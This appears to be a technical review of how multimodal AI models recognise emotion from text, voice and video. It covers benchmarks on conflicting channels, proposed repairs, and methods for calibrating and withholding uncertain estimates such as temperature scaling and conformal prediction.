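Jing and Laban then tested whether errors were more likely when incongruence scores were high. Their main results concern gpt-audio-1.5, an OpenAI model that takes in sound and text. They adjusted for the emotion, the length of the clip and how typical its words and voice were. When the model received both the transcript and the sound, each one-standard-deviation rise in the incongruence score was associated with odds of error 1.25 times as high on eNTERFACE, 1.20 times on CMU-MOSEI and 1.15 times on MELD. These effects are small. With a simple prompt, gpt-audio-1.5 was wrong on 42% of MELD utterances, and multiplying its odds of error by 1.15 would raise that figure to about 45%.

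The result doesn't extend to audio language models in general. Qwen2-Audio also made more errors on eNTERFACE when the score was high, but neither Qwen2.5-Omni nor the much weaker GLM-4-Voice showed a significant effect on samples from MELD and CMU-MOSEI.

In a control experiment, gpt-audio-1.5 received only the transcripts of CMU-MOSEI. A high score was still associated with higher odds of error, by a factor of 1.22, slightly more than when the model also had the sound. A conflict between words and voice can't explain this increase, because the model had no voice to process. The score may simply identify transcripts that are hard to interpret. The sound clearly mattered only on eNTERFACE, where a high score was associated with fewer errors from text alone but more errors when the model also had the recording.

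The size of the effect also depends on choices in the analysis. On CMU-MOSEI, the model gave no usable answer for about 15% of utterances, and in a simpler version of the analysis, the effect disappeared when Jing and Laban counted those cases as errors instead of excluding them. On MELD, the effect did not hold when they used a different model to measure the voice. Jing and Laban describe the effect as consistent in direction but not in size, though this description fits gpt-audio-1.5 better than the other models.

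On eNTERFACE, Jing and Laban trained simple classifiers on the six numbers behind the score, three for the text and three for the voice. These classifiers, by contrast, reached 85% to 96% accuracy and did better on utterances with a conflict. This can happen if angry actors in a dataset tend to combine certain words with a certain tone. A large gap between the two is then a clue to anger, which a classifier can learn from labelled examples.

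The language models had no such training on the dataset, so the contrast may reflect training rather than how each system combines evidence. The contrast also comes from a single collection of scripted sentences whose wording identifies the emotion almost perfectly, which is rarely true of conversation.

### Clips with misleading words

Wang and colleagues built a harder test, MR-Bench. Its main part has 900 short clips, and the model must judge whether the speaker's sentiment in each is positive or negative. In 620 of them, the words suggest the wrong sentiment, for example because the speaker is being sarcastic or polite. In the other 280, the words are right but the face or a gesture is misleading.

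To choose the 620 clips, Wang and colleagues first gave transcripts of candidate clips to four text-only language models and kept the clips that at least three models got wrong. Three people then judged each remaining clip from the transcript, then the muted video, then the full clip. Wang and colleagues kept a clip only if most of them judged it wrongly from the transcript but correctly from the full clip.

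Models without special training on the task all scored below the 50% or so expected from guessing. The best, Qwen2-Audio-7B, answered 32.7% of the 620 clips correctly from the sound alone. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received both the video and the sound, got 28.7%.

However, this doesn't prove that the models ignored voices and faces. Wang and colleagues swapped "positive" and "negative" in the answers of a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the swapped answers were right on 94.4% of the clips. The figure is so high largely because they kept only clips whose transcripts text models misread, and Qwen2.5-7B was one of the four models used to choose them. A model can therefore score high on these clips by always giving the opposite of what the words suggest. The same method is right on only 0.7% of the other 280 clips, so the two sets are best used together.

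Stronger evidence comes from giving the same model the same clip twice, with and without the transcript:

| Accuracy on the 620 clips | Muted video | Muted video with transcript |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 68.9% | 15.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 67.7% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1% | 13.2% |

Adding the transcript lowered accuracy by between 46 and 53 percentage points. The models had often identified the right answer from the face and gestures, but changed to a wrong one when given the transcript.

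The scores in the left column are less impressive than they look, because always answering "negative" would score 61.9%. On the IEMOCAP clips, where that answer would score only 51%, InternVL3 scored 73% from the muted video and 22% with the transcript. So at least this model could extract useful evidence from the video but failed to use it when it also had the transcript.

Sarcasm was especially difficult. On 53 clips from a sarcasm dataset, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 4% right with video and sound. Wang and colleagues' small fusion model, trained on other clips from that dataset, got 88%, but it got 83% from the words alone. All 53 clips have negative labels, so the trained model may have learned to label most remarks in this dataset as negative rather than to recognise sarcasm.

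The models that Wang and colleagues tested without special training have three to eight billion parameters and are much less capable than the leading commercial systems. Within one family, going from three to seven billion parameters raised accuracy from 25.8% to 28.7%. That range of sizes is too narrow to predict what a much larger model would do.

### Whether the words or the voice win

On two benchmarks, EmoMM and CA-MER, models make too little use of the face. In EmoMM they rely mostly on the text instead, while in CA-MER, which Han and colleagues built, they rely on the audio.

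EmoMM combines the 2,000 English clips with 2,000 from CH-SIMS v2, and models rate the sentiment of each clip on a five-step scale from negative to positive. In clips where exactly one channel contradicted the overall label, the models were right 85.7% of the time when the text was correct and 70.6% when the video was correct, with audio in between. These figures understate the difference because two of the three channels are correct in every such clip. When Sun and colleagues removed one channel and left two that contradicted each other, the models were right 80.6% of the time if the text was correct and 57.8% if the video was.

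CA-MER has 1,500 clips from films and television, split equally into three groups. In one group, only the video matches the overall emotion, in another only the audio does, and in the third both do. Models describe the emotion in their own words and explain it. Emotion-LLaMA's accuracy was 59.9% when only the audio matched and 47.7% when only the video did. VITA-1.5 scored 57.5% and 49.4% on the same two groups.

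Differences between the models can't easily explain why the benchmarks disagree, because VITA-1.5 appears in both. The labels explain more of the disagreement, because CA-MER has no separate label for the words, which are also part of the audio. Some of what Han and colleagues call reliance on audio may therefore be reliance on wording, which would fit EmoMM's results. However, mPLUG-Owl3, which received video and text but no sound, did about equally well on clips where the audio was right (41.1%) and clips where the video was right (40.7%). It should have done better on the first group if the words had favoured the audio's label, so the voice itself probably contributes to the gap.

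Differences between the tasks could account for the rest. EmoMM tests only how well models judge how positive the speaker is, and words reveal valence better than tone does. CA-MER involves nine emotions, including anger, worry and sadness, which are all unpleasant but differ in arousal. The voice is the best guide to arousal, so a model that relies on the text for sentiment might reasonably rely on the voice for these emotions. None of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would give the same model both tasks on one set of clips, with separate labels for words and tone.

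The overall label matters too, because it determines which channel counts as correct. In EmoMM's English clips, the overall label was closest to the text label, with an average gap of 0.8 steps on the five-step scale, compared with 1.4 for the face. In the Chinese clips, it was closest to the voice label (0.5 steps) and furthest from the text label (0.7). A model that always followed the words would therefore look better in English than in Chinese.

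GPT-4o drafted CA-MER's labels for each channel, Emotion-LLaMA drafted those for the whole clip, and three people checked them. If Emotion-LLaMA already favoured the audio, its drafts may have put more clips into the group where the audio counts as right, which is the group it did best on. VITA-1.5 had no part in the labelling, and its gap was smaller, at 8 points compared with 12 for Emotion-LLaMA.

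Both teams give the same explanation for why models neglect the face. Video gives a language model far more tokens than sound does, 256 to 1 in Emotion-LLaMA. Most video tokens represent background or parts of the picture that don't change, so the model's attention spreads thinly over them, while a single audio token gets a large share.

Experiments support this. When Han and colleagues retrained Emotion-LLaMA with up to 256 copies of the audio token, which added no new information, the bias reversed and the model did better when the video was right. Sun and colleagues masked everything in the video except the person. On clips where the channels conflicted, adding the original video to the text and audio made the models slightly worse, while adding the masked video made them better.

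Token counts can't be the only reason, because they don't explain why text outranks sound in EmoMM. Zhong and colleagues attribute the dominance of text in older systems to feature quality, since those systems combined text features from a pretrained language model with much cruder measurements of the voice and face. Wang and colleagues point out that the language model in newer systems learned from text first, and that attending to the words also improves scores on sentiment datasets.

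Conflicts between channels affect more capable models less. In EmoMM, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.9% on clips whose channels agreed and 56.2% on those with a conflict, a drop of 3.6 points. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B fell by 5.6 points, from 52.1% to 46.5%. Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may lose even less. Gemini 3 Pro also got two in five clips wrong when the channels agreed, which was a much bigger problem than the accuracy it lost to conflicts.

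### Repairs and what they cost

Each of the three teams that built a benchmark also proposed a repair.

CoVeR, a method from Wang and colleagues, trains a fusion model to make predictions from each channel alone as well as from all of them together. If the prediction from the voice or face clearly contradicts the prediction from the text, CoVeR stops using that clip to train the combined prediction. In an optional "robust" mode, the contradicting channels can also override the combined prediction when the system is in use.

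CHASE, from Sun and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small network that estimates whether the channels conflict and which to rely on, then shifts the model's attention accordingly. MoSEAR, from Han and colleagues, adds separate trainable parts for visual and other tokens, and moves attention from sound to video where the model favours sound most strongly.

The table compares each system before and after its repair. The rows use different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

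| Repair | Accuracy on clips with a conflict | Accuracy on other clips | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVeR, normal mode | 58.8% → 61.7% | 93.1% → 93.6% (misleading face) | 5.7 times the training time |
| CoVeR, robust mode | 58.8% → 63.0% | 93.1% → 84.8% (misleading face) | Also takes six times as long to answer |
| CHASE on Qwen2.5-Omni | 46.5% → 51.3% | 52.1% → 53.2% (channels agree) | Needs access to the model's internals |
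| CHASE on VITA-1.5 | 47.8% → 53.0% | 53.1% → 53.8% (channels agree) | Needs access to the model's internals |
| MoSEAR, video right | 47.7% → 58.4% | 59.2% → 67.7% (channels agree) | 200 million added parameters and new training |
| MoSEAR, audio right | 59.9% → 65.3% | as above | as above |

CoVeR's gain on misleading words is about as large as the variation between training runs, and its score of 61.7% is no better than always answering "negative". A more convincing sign of progress is that it loses fewer correct answers when text is added. Among the clips that the original model got right from voice and face, adding the text made 32.2% wrong. With CoVeR, the figure was still 30.1%.

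CHASE's improvement is clearer on clips whose channels conflict, at about five points for both models. On clips whose channels agree, however, Qwen2.5-Omni's macro-F1 fell from 44.3% to 39.6% even though its accuracy rose slightly, so it must have become worse at some of the rarer labels. Developers can't use CHASE on a commercial model they can reach only through its programming interface. Wang and colleagues tried a similar method on their own fusion model. It raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.2% when the words were misleading, but lowered it from 93.1% to 91.2% when the face was misleading.

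MoSEAR has the largest gains and improves all three groups of clips. Han and colleagues also tested a simpler method that increases attention to video everywhere. On Emotion-LLaMA, this raised the average of accuracy and recall from 49.6% to 52.1% when the video was right, but lowered it from 55.8% to 54.0% when the audio was right. Moving attention only where the imbalance was strongest avoided that loss. On a separate set of film clips, MoSEAR had a higher average than Emotion-LLaMA but did worse on one emotion, recognising 74.4% of sad clips compared with 80.2%.

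Because clear conflicts are fairly rare, a fix that helps with them can still lower accuracy overall. Wang and colleagues tested a simple rule in which a voice or face judgement that clearly contradicts the text overrules an ordinary fusion model. On the CH-SIMS v2 test set, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 72.3% on the 73 clips with misleading words, but fell from 93.7% to 86.8% on the 457 clips whose channels all agreed. This means about 10 more correct answers in the first group and 32 fewer in the second. The rule fails because the model often misjudges single channels, so many of the contradictions it acts on don't exist.

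Giving the model instructions in its prompt takes far fewer resources, but the results are mixed. Jing and Laban gave gpt-audio-1.5 a second prompt with cues for each emotion and instructions for resolving conflicts. When the model had both transcript and sound, its accuracy with this prompt rose from 87.3% to 90.7% on eNTERFACE but fell from 58.0% to 54.0% on MELD. Jing and Laban also describe experiments by Billa in which audio language models mostly followed the transcript when the voice contradicted it, even when told to trust the voice.

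Earlier turns of the conversation helped more consistently. On 704 utterances from MELD, adding them raised gpt-audio-1.5's accuracy from 54.8% to 57.5% when the model had only the transcript, and from 52.3% to 56.5% when it also had the audio.

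## Whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy

An assistant could cope with many recognition errors if the system's confidence dropped whenever an error was likely. In a well-calibrated system, confidence matches accuracy, so about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Even a system that is right on only half of all clips is well calibrated if it gives all its answers about 50% confidence, and an assistant can then treat them with suitable caution.

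### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 70% was the right level of confidence. Researchers instead sort many answers into groups with similar confidence, often 10 or 15 groups, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

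$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $n$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a system answers 200 clips. On 100 of them its confidence is 90%, and 70 of those answers are right. On the other 100 its confidence is 60%, and 60 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so

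$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{200} \times 0.20 + \frac{100}{200} \times 0 = 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. The system is overconfident when it is most sure, and an assistant that acts only on answers above 80% would be acting on exactly those.

A system can have a low ECE without being useful. On the earlier test set of 80 neutral, 12 angry and 8 happy clips, a system that always answers "neutral" with 80% confidence has an ECE of zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that ECE depends on the number of groups, and that a model with high accuracy can get a low ECE by being very confident about everything. For example, a model with 95% accuracy and 99% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 4 points.

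The average calibration error can also be low while one group is badly calibrated. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, adding a network that estimates confidence cut the ECE from 1.75 to 0.43 points, but the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any one group rose slightly, from 20.0 to 21.2 points.

The Brier score uses the probabilities of all the emotions, not just the top one. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) defines it as

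$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_c (p_{ic} - y_{ic})^2,$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the system gives emotion $c$ for clip $i$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 for the labelled emotion and 0 for the others. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. An estimate of happy 0.665, neutral 0.245 and angry 0.090 scores 0.18 if the label is happy and 1.33 if it is angry. Unlike ECE, the Brier score penalises uninformative answers. If the system that always answers "neutral" gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, its Brier score is 0.34, while a system that identified every clip with certainty would score 0.

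Brier scores from different papers aren't always comparable. *EmoCaliber* (2025), which concerns emotion in pictures, uses only the stated confidence, comparing it with 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. Calculated this way, the score for the estimate above would be 0.11 instead of 0.18 if the label is happy.

### Temperature scaling

Developers can often repair overconfidence without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

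$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives

$$p = \left(\frac{2.718}{5.367},\ \frac{1.649}{5.367},\ \frac{1}{5.367}\right) = (0.506,\ 0.307,\ 0.186).$$

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number, called the temperature, doesn't change their order, so the system's top answer and accuracy stay the same. A temperature above 1 lowers the system's confidence, while one below 1 raises it to correct underconfidence. Developers choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on labelled clips the model wasn't trained on.

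Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Emotion as a Distribution*, Lin, Yang and Chen (2026) trained a four-emotion classifier on the voice and transcripts of IEMOCAP and tested it on new speakers. Its ECE was about 20 points. They then fitted the temperature on recording sessions outside the test set, which gave an average of about 2.7 and cut the ECE on the test clips to about 2 points. At that temperature, the 66.5% in the example above would fall to 46%.

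The same network's second output, a probability for each of 81 cells in a grid of valence and arousal, was underconfident. The region of the grid that should have contained the raters' average score 50% of the time contained it 66% of the time. A temperature of about 0.74 lowered this to 55%. One output of a network can therefore be overconfident while another is underconfident, so each needs its own temperature.

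A single temperature can't correct every pattern of errors. If a system is overconfident about angry clips and underconfident about sad ones, a temperature that improves calibration on one group will worsen it on the other.

### Overconfidence in recent systems

Wu and colleagues compared the calibration of UEmo-D1 with that of eight other models. The table shows some of these models, with ECE in percentage points and the Brier score on a scale from 0 to 2.

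| Model | ECE, average of six tasks | ECE, voice | Brier, voice | Accuracy, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEmo-D1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.36 | 72.8% |
| OneEmo | 13.2 | 19.1 | 0.87 | 27.5% |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 17.8 | 12.9 | 0.64 | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 19.9 | 17.2 | 0.61 | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.6 | 45.5 | 0.96 | 46.8% |
| AffectGPT | 38.7 | 46.2 | 1.13 | 23.0% |

Qwen3-Omni was right on fewer than half of the voice clips. If it was overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence was about 92%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE (46.8 plus 45.5). Its Brier score was worse than it would have been if it had given every emotion the same probability, so a developer would have done better to ignore its probabilities. Equal probabilities would score between 0.75 and 0.88 on these tests, depending on the number of options. Emotion-LLaMA was right less than half as often as Qwen3-Omni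 on the same task, but its ECE was much lower because its confidence was also low.

The clips used to train UEmo-D1 and fit its temperature came largely from the datasets it was tested on, so its results show how good calibration can be on familiar data. Temperature scaling, with a fitted temperature of 1.079, lowered the average ECE only from 5.0 to 4.7 points.

UEmo-D1's appendix shows that the model's accuracy on faces follows its confidence fairly well from 50% upwards but deviates more below that. The 49% for "happy" in the train example would fall just inside this less reliable range. On voice clips, low-confidence answers are so rare in several test sets that their accuracy is hard to estimate. On the unfamiliar art images of Abstract and ArtPhoto, UEmo-D1 is overconfident across much of the confidence range.

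The calibration comparison leaves out the closed commercial models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. It requires a probability for every listed option, but Wu and colleagues ran these models only in their usual answering mode, which returns just an answer. A developer can't infer from good accuracy in that mode whether to trust a stated confidence.

Language models that process only text can be overconfident too. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no questions about emotions in written scenes. The models' average confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the answer tokens, ranged from 92% to 99.8%, but their accuracy was 71% to 84%. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 14.9 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B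 to 23.2 for Gemma-2-2B.

The same study had the models rate their confidence in writing on a scale from 1 to 5. For several models, these ratings were too low instead of too high. Mistral-Nemo's were fairly accurate, with ECEs of 9.0 and 7.8 points. A developer who can only read a model's text therefore can't assume that its written confidence reflects the underlying probabilities.

Usama and Jung reduced the ECE on IEMOCAP from 15.3 points, for a system that joins features and applies softmax, to 4.2 with their evidence-based fusion. They also compared their system with other ways to improve calibration:

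| Method | ECE (points) | Accuracy | Runs per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with attention | 14.7 | 80.3% | 1 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 7.8 | 80.3% | 1 |
| Average of 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off | 6.5 | 81.1% | 30 |
| Average of five separately trained models | 4.8 | 82.6% | 5 |
| Evidence-based fusion | 4.2 | 84.3% | 1 |

Temperature scaling alone removed nearly half of the calibration error, and the five-model average almost matched the new system but took five times the computation. Lin and colleagues, who used the same dataset and four emotions and also tested on new speakers, reduced the error to about 2 points with temperature scaling alone. Evidence-based fusion is therefore not the only way to get good calibration, though it has other benefits when a channel fails.

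On the YouTube monologues of CMU-MOSEI, Usama and Jung's system had an ECE of 5.2 points and an accuracy of 54.8%, so its confidence was appropriately low. Their Brier scores are less trustworthy, because they report 0.198 for both IEMOCAP and CMU-MOSEI despite the difference in accuracy. On the scale from 0 to 2, each wrong answer scores at least 0.5, so a system that is wrong on 45% of clips can't average below about 0.23.

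Overconfidence is common in these systems. In a reassessment of emotion recognition in conversation, published in *Pattern Recognition*, Tu and colleagues name overconfidence as one of the field's three main problems. They conclude that calibration plays a crucial role in making the models more reliable and fair.

But some systems are underconfident. In 2023, Chou, Goncalves and colleagues, in *The Importance of Calibration*, tested classifiers that give a separate yes or no for each of eight emotions in podcast clips. The basic classifier was underconfident, with an average ECE of 33.5 points, and temperature scaling reduced this only to 27.6 points. These figures measure confidence in yes-or-no answers, so they aren't directly comparable with those for a single choice among emotions. *When to Call an LLM* (2026) describes a combination of classifiers that was slightly underconfident on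 three datasets, with an ECE below 5 points on each and no calibration step. Whether a system is overconfident or underconfident depends on the model and its training, so developers have to measure its calibration.

### How training changes confidence

Wu and colleagues trained UEmo-D1 with one pass through its training data. A second pass raised the average ECE from 4.7 to 10.5 points, and a third raised it to 14.2. Accuracy fell slightly, from 75.6% to 74.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A model trained repeatedly on the same clips can memorise their labels, including those on which raters disagreed, and its confidence then matches its accuracy better on the memorised clips than on new ones.

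Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones, had a similar effect. A common version called GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.1 points but increased the ECE to 9.3.

A small calculation shows why rewarding right answers can cause overconfidence. Suppose that 70% of clips of a certain kind have the label "happy" and 30% have the label "neutral", and the model can't tell them apart. If it answers "happy" with probability $p$, its expected reward is

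$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest when $p$ is 1. The reward therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty. Ordinary training on labels instead minimises the cross-entropy loss, which averages

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

over these clips. This is lowest when $p$ is 0.7, the true share.

Wu and colleagues also tried RLCR, a version of reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence as well as right answers. It produced an ECE of 7.6 points, which was better than with GRPO but worse than without reinforcement learning. A developer who fine-tunes a well-calibrated emotion model to improve its answers should therefore recheck its calibration.

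### Confidence in a label and confidence in a feeling

All these calibration figures use the dataset's label as the right answer. If the label is a majority vote, a well-calibrated confidence of 90% means the system's answer will match the vote in 90% of cases. It doesn't mean 90% of people would agree with the answer, or that there is a 90% chance the speaker feels that way.

Chou and colleagues describe a podcast clip that five raters labelled neutral, neutral, sad, angry and disgusted. Neutral becomes the label because it gets the most votes. A classifier that predicted the raters' votes perfectly would give neutral 40% and sad, angry and disgusted 20% each. On clips with votes like these, its top answer would always match the label, so its expected calibration error (ECE) would be 60 points and it would look badly underconfident. A classifier that gave neutral 98% would have an ECE of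 only 2 points, even though three of the five raters chose something else.

The classifier that outputs 40% is well calibrated when tested against individual raters instead of the majority vote, because its top answer matches a randomly chosen rater's in 40% of cases. Researchers can run this test on any dataset that publishes the individual votes. Without it, they may not notice that a system with a low expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels has learned to ignore disagreement among raters.

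Low confidence is also a poor guide to which clips people disagree about. Lin and colleagues compared the spread of their system's probabilities over the grid of valence and arousal with how split the raters' votes were. The correlation was only about 0.09, and it was close to zero when they tested the system on another dataset. An assistant shouldn't treat an uncertain estimate as evidence that the user has mixed feelings.

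The gap between labels and feelings lowers the confidence further. Suppose a system is 90% sure of the raters' majority label, and its confidence is well calibrated. Suppose also that this label matches the person's own report 70% of the time. The chance that the system's answer matches the report is then roughly

$$0.90 \times 0.70 = 0.63.$$

These numbers are illustrative. The calculation assumes that the label matches the report equally often whether or not the system predicts the label correctly, and that the system's answer never matches the report when it differs from the label. Without the second assumption, the result could be up to three percentage points higher ($0.10 \times 0.30$). Without either assumption, it could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on whether the system tends to fail on the same clips as the raters.

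The same calculation gives 54% when it uses the 60% rate at which the IEMOCAP actors' own labels matched the majority vote, although those actors were judging acted emotions.

Fitting a temperature to the same labels can't correct this, because that only makes the confidence match the raters' labels. A developer could fit a second temperature to clips for which people had reported their own feelings, lowering the 90% to nearer 63%. The system's top answers would stay the same, including any mistakes it had learned from the raters. Lin and colleagues, whose system is meant to support counsellors, state that it estimates what raters would perceive and doesn't diagnose internal states.

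### Groups of users and new settings

A system can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group. Suppose a system gives every answer 80% confidence. It is right 85% of the time for nine tenths of its users and 35% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is 45 points too high for one user in ten.

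Researchers can find such a problem by calculating the ECE separately for each group. Usama and Jung did this for emotions and found little variation, from 3.8 points for neutral clips to 4.9 for angry ones. Lin and colleagues found no reliable difference between men and women in accuracy for the four emotions, but the system's arousal estimates agreed better with the raters for women (a CCC of 0.70) than for men (0.62). The CCC measures how well the system tracks arousal, and the system's confidence could differ between men and women in another way.

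A change of setting can also break calibration. A temperature fitted on clean recordings doesn't account for the noise in kitchens or cars. If that noise lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% while average confidence stays at 80%, the ECE is at least 20 points. UEmo-D1's overconfidence about art images is a milder case of the same problem.

Developers can recalibrate a model if they have labelled examples from the new setting. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* fitted a separate temperature for each model and each set of test texts. After this step, the expected calibration error (ECE) of text encoders was between 4.6 and 5.8 points on familiar kinds of text, and between 5.7 and 6.5 on unfamiliar ones. For two newer models that output probabilities directly, Jev and OpenAI Decisions, it was between 3.7 and 5.3. However, a company that launches an assistant in a new country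 has no labelled examples from there at first, and users are unlikely to supply them.

Even when confidence no longer matches accuracy, it may still separate correct answers from wrong ones. Usama and Jung trained their system on the English recordings of IEMOCAP and tested it on the Korean dataset KEMDy20 without further training. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 96.8% for a version trained on the Korean data. When they kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose to over 90%. The average conflict between channels was 0.342 on KEMDy20, up from 0.126 on IEMOCAP. A developer could use such a rise as a sign that the system was operating in unfamiliar conditions.

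### Withholding uncertain estimates

An assistant can abstain from using an estimate when confidence is low, for example by responding as it would to a neutral user or by passing the case to a person. The share of clips that the system answers is its coverage, and the share of those answers that are wrong is its risk. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage.

Suppose a system classifies ten clips, and its three wrong answers rank seventh, ninth and tenth in confidence. If it gives all ten answers, the risk is 30%. If it withholds the two least confident, one of the remaining eight is wrong, so the risk is 12.5%. If it gives only the six most confident, the risk is zero.

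The area under the curve is the average risk over every possible cut-off. Here it is 0.079, and lower is better. A random ordering of the ten answers would give 0.30 on average, and the best possible ordering, with all three errors at the end, would give 0.065.

Abstention depends on how a system's confidence ranks its answers, which calibration doesn't measure. A system that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which answers to withhold. An overconfident system may still be more confident when it is right. Temperature scaling never changes how clips rank by confidence when there are only two possible emotions, but it can when there are more.

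Lin and colleagues tested whether their grid of valence and arousal could improve on the classifier's ordinary confidence. They ranked answers by entropy, which is higher the more evenly the system spreads its probabilities over the grid's 81 cells. Entropy was worse at identifying errors, with an area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) of 0.210, compared with 0.169 for ordinary confidence and about 0.295 for a random order. Median entropy was nearly the same for right answers (3.48) as for wrong ones (3.54), on a scale that goes up to 4.39. Withholding the fifth of clips with the highest entropy still raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.3%.

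Usama and Jung used the conflict between voice and text to choose clips for human review. On IEMOCAP, reviewing the 20% of clips with the most conflict caught 80.2% of the system's errors. The table compares this with other ways to choose the same number of clips.

| Clips chosen by | Errors caught | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.1% | 0.170 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 58.3% | 0.118 |
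| Conflict, without training it to predict errors | 71.2% | 0.094 |
| Conflict, with that training | 80.2% | 0.071 |
| A separate network trained to predict errors | 80.9% | 0.074 |

The system is wrong on about 157 clips in 1,000. If people review the 200 clips with the most conflict, they catch about 126 of those errors and also check about 74 answers that were already right. The other 800 clips still contain about 31 errors, a risk of 4%. If people chose the 200 clips by entropy instead, about 65 errors would remain in the other 800, a risk of 8%.

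Conflict is also easier to interpret than an error score. People independently judged how much the words and voice disagreed in 300 clips, and their judgements correlated at 0.57 with conflict and at 0.34 with the score from the separate error-predicting network. Clips flagged for review because of conflict therefore often contain a real mismatch between words and voice.

Some errors occur with little conflict between channels. In one IEMOCAP clip, laughter resembled crying, and the system labelled a happy speaker as sad. Both channels suggested sadness, so the conflict between them was only 0.12, and a review that selected clips by conflict would probably have missed this one.

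The headline result of 80% also depends on the system being fairly accurate. On CMU-MOSEI, where it is wrong on 45% of clips, reviewing a fifth of the clips could catch at most 44% of the errors, even with a perfect ranking. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are always right, although the IEMOCAP raters often disagreed.

Chou and colleagues warn that if a system is underconfident, abstaining below a fixed confidence threshold may reject many correct answers. *When to Call an LLM* treats mild underconfidence as the safer error because its system passes uncertain turns of a conversation to a large language model, and an unnecessary referral only costs some money. The same mistake would be more expensive if the referral went to a slow human reviewer. The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

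The answers a system withholds aren't a random sample. In *When to Call an LLM*, clips with rarer labels were more likely than average to be referred on the MELD and CMU-MOSI datasets, but less likely on IEMOCAP. If anger is rare and hard to recognize, a system can improve its accuracy on the clips it answers by answering mostly neutral ones. Its risk-coverage curve then looks good, but the system is little help to a developer who wants to find angry customers. Xue and colleagues propose "trusted" versions of accuracy and F1 that take a confidence threshold into account. These scores are most informative when reported with coverage, both overall and for each emotion.

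### Sets of emotions with guaranteed coverage

Instead of withholding an uncertain answer, a system can output several possible emotions. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the right label at a guaranteed rate, such as 90%. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRouter*, apply a common version to emotion recognition. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects $n$ labelled clips that the model wasn't trained on. For each one, the nonconformity score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A high score means that the model considered the correct label unlikely.
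2. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
3. For a new clip, the set contains every emotion whose probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

With 99 clips and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If it is 0.85, an emotion needs a probability of at least 0.15 to enter the set. The estimate with happy at 0.665, neutral at 0.245 and angry at 0.090 then gives the set "happy or neutral". An estimate with 0.95 for happy gives "happy" alone, and one with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 gives all three emotions. A larger set therefore indicates more uncertainty in the model's estimate.

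The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new clip is the same kind of clip as the 99 in the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, and when it does, the correct label is in the prediction set. As *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) explains, the argument requires no assumption about the model or its training data. Even if the model is poor or overconfident, the prediction set has a 90% chance of containing the correct label, though it is usually larger.

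Conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration clips and the new clip wouldn't change how probable the data are. This holds for a random sample from one dataset, but not if all the calibration clips come from a studio and the new clip comes from a new user in a noisy car. In *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, Yu, Long and Tang (2025) tested conformal prediction on IEMOCAP and reached the promised coverage, but they note that changes of speaker, session and sound often violate the assumption in practice.

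One variant of the standard method is designed for changing conditions and compares each new clip with five calibration clips. The paper that proposes it reports a test that moved from IEMOCAP to another acted collection, TESS, in which the variant kept coverage high and the standard method did not. However, the published procedure uses each clip's correct label to prepare for the next one, and an assistant never receives those labels.

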